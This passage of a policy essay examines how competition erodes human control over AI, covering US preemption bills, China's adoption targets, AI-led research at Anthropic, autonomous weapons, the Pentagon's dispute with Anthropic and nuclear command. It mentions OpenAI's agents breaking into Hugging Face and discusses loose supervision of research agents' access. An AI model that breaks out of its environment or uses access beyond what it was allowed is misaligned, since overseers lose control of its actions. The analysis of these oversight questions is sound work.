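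An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override requires an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte. One safety group criticised it as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

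Senate negotiators wanted a similar exchange with stronger federal powers. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of unsafe models. By late September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate commerce committee, told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that any committee work on the bill would have to wait until after the November election.

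The House wording would probably spare most limits on how people use machines, such as California's robotaxi permits or the Illinois law on AI therapy, because these limits don't target how models are developed. State rules for the laboratories would be more at risk.

### A target for adoption

Chinese officials are under pressure to meet the State Council's target of more than 70% use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer whose views China Policy summarises, says the May 2026 Opinions on agents help by giving government bodies, state companies and large platforms rules for trials and wider use. Cautious managers can then cite a rule to justify using agents, so limits can speed up adoption.

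The target allows human approval and also covers devices such as phones, so the country could meet it with little autonomous work. The risk lies with the last offices to adopt. They presumably have the most sensitive work or the most worried managers, and a voluntary rollout would not have forced them to adopt.

Beijing has competitive motives too. About two weeks before the Opinions appeared, it blocked a foreign takeover of the AI agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal.

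The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* describes a turn towards practical adjustment in the EU, the United States and China, and warns that it could become a euphemism for retreat. The worry is fair, but it doesn't show that one government loosened its rules because another had. The European Commission proposed its delay in November 2025, about three weeks before Trump's order, although American officials had been criticising European technology rules all year. The clearest case of regulatory competition here is Colorado, where the threat came from companies that could choose another state.

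### AI that develops AI

Competition is probably most intense in AI developers' own research, which outsiders can hardly see. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact share is uncertain, but an error large enough to reverse the trend seems unlikely. People supervised this work, but the estimate doesn't measure how closely. A researcher might have read every experimental plan or only a weekly summary.

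Time saved in research accumulates. Suppose that careful human review lengthens the development of each new model from ten months to twelve. After three models, a laboratory that requires this review is six months behind a rival that doesn't. By then the rival may also have AI that is better at research, because each model helps to build the next. Both the 8 and the 5 in the game would grow with every round.

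*L*, meanwhile, is small, because no customer or passer-by is involved unless something escapes from the laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, is one of the few rules that cover internal use. It requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That amount would be negligible to a company that expects a six-month lead to be worth billions. The House draft could also suspend state laws like SB 53.

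Laboratories still have their own reasons to supervise research agents. An agent that runs a badly designed experiment for a week wastes expensive computing time, and one that corrupts results unnoticed could spoil the next model. These risks give laboratories reason to check the quality of the research, but less reason to check what the agents can access while they work, which outsiders would also want to know.

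### Weapons

A state has more to lose in the game than a company does, because it may lose a war rather than customers. Armed forces also avoid most of the lawsuits that determine the size of *L*.

American policy does not require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which depend on the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden missile attacks are exempt from these reviews, since a person could not approve every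 shot in time. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need.

The firm requirement is therefore that the weapon be approved long before anyone fires it. A transport regulator similarly approves a robotaxi and then lets it drive, but the robotaxi company can be sued.

China has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In papers for United Nations talks in 2018 and 2022, it listed five basic characteristics: the weapon is lethal, no human controls it at any stage, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunts tanks on its own but has an off switch would not qualify. Few generals would want a weapon that they couldn't stop and that might attack anyone, so banning it would barely restrict China's armed forces.

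Both governments thus endorse human judgment or control in general terms and leave themselves free to decide later what to allow. Their similar positions are not good evidence that each solved the problem independently, because their diplomats have discussed the subject in the same forum since 2014.

The war in Ukraine shows how combat can reduce human control over weapons without anyone deciding to remove it. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio, and jamming tends to break the link as the drone nears its target. Engineers responded with software that keeps the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two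 drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The pilot still selects the target, but may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view during the last few seconds.

That same year, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The agency is not a neutral source on Russian weapons, but its claim is technically plausible, and Ukrainian engineers had reason to prepare for such a drone whether or not the claim was true.

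Both armies responded to jamming with more autonomy, but they also began to fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them. Jamming does not affect the cable. It adds weight and can snag, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming disrupted the radio link, and human control survived where engineers found another way to connect the pilot to the drone.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

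In February 2026, the American government ordered a stop to its use of Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that choose targets with nobody involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, so the limit on them could lapse as the models improve.

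Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth also moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the February order. Under the terms it published, the Pentagon may not use its system to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or the department's policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, so the Pentagon decides how far this term restricts it. OpenAI argued that its technical arrangements gave further protection, including running the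 models only in the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. The cloud-only limit is firmer because it concerns what the system can reach.

In the two-company game, a company is penalized for removing a limit, but here the buyer penalized the company that kept one. If the penalty for keeping a limit is 4, the penalty for removing it has to exceed 12, rather than 8, before both companies keep it. No American court or regulator was threatening a supplier with such a penalty.

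### Nuclear command

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment. Unlike the rules on judges or AI agents, this limit was coordinated.

The pledge also required little sacrifice. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar one in 2022, and Chinese leaders probably didn't want software to start a nuclear war either. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate after a first strike, so it gains little by letting a machine save a few minutes, and acting on a false alarm could lead to its own destruction. In the terms of the game, a state that removes the person from the decision gains almost nothing and risks catastrophe, even with no court to punish it.

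A state that doubts its leaders would survive a first strike has more reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate after an attack on Moscow, but by most accounts it left the final decision to launch to officers in a bunker. In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov showed the value of human judgment when he correctly decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

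The Lima statement provides for no inspections, and it would be hard to design any. Neither side can see how much the other's early-warning officers rely on software. A president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow a high-confidence recommendation from a machine. Russia was not a party to the statement, and it didn't cover drones or other conventional weapons, where both sides would have lost something by giving up autonomy.

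### What still binds a rival abroad

Liability survives commercial competition better than the fear of foreign rivals suggests, because it applies wherever a product is sold. A Chinese or American company that sells in Germany faces the same product liability law there as a German one, and if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim from the importer. The foreign rival in the earlier example escapes the penalty only in markets where the law doesn't apply. But a victim can rarely sue a foreign state for what its army does in war, and American law bars claims against the federal government over its forces' combat activities in wartime.

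Limits set by insurers give way sooner. An insurer that demands human approval can lose the customer to one that doesn't, at least until a large loss makes both insurers more cautious. Armed forces mostly don't buy liability cover for combat, and commercial policies commonly exclude war, so insurers have no say over a foreign army's drones.

Government purchasing is a powerful way to enforce limits where the state is the main customer, as it is for weapons. The Pentagon enforces Directive 3000.09 this way, since a weapon that fails the review has no lawful American military buyer. But such limits don't bind a rival's suppliers. The state is also competing with that rival, so when it comes to believe that a limit is helping its enemy, it can use the same contracts to remove the limit.

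Public anger puts pressure on companies whose failures people can film. It works badly when every company is punished, as with China's reported freeze on robotaxi permits, because a company that is punished for its rival's accident has less reason to be careful. California's freeway ban covered only Waymo, which left other companies with a reason to avoid the same mistake. In war, much of the evidence is secret, and people tend to be angrier about their own soldiers' deaths than about a machine's mistakes that harm the other side.

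Operators' own incentives are weak in a market where speed wins customers, but of the five pressures, only they clearly affect a rival who cannot be sued, insured or voted out. Where no court can impose *L*, *L* consists mostly of the damage that a side's machines do to that side. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. The panel called for more human control, without pressure from any enemy, insurer or treaty.

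Chinese and Russian commanders also have reason to want weapons that recognize friendly aircraft and obey an order to stop. The Chinese Communist Party has a further reason, because it insists on commanding the army itself and is unlikely to want weapons that nobody can recall. American planners can therefore expect some limits on Chinese weapons without trusting China. Those limits would protect Chinese forces and the Party's authority over them, but they would do much less to protect civilians from a weapon that was working as its commander intended.
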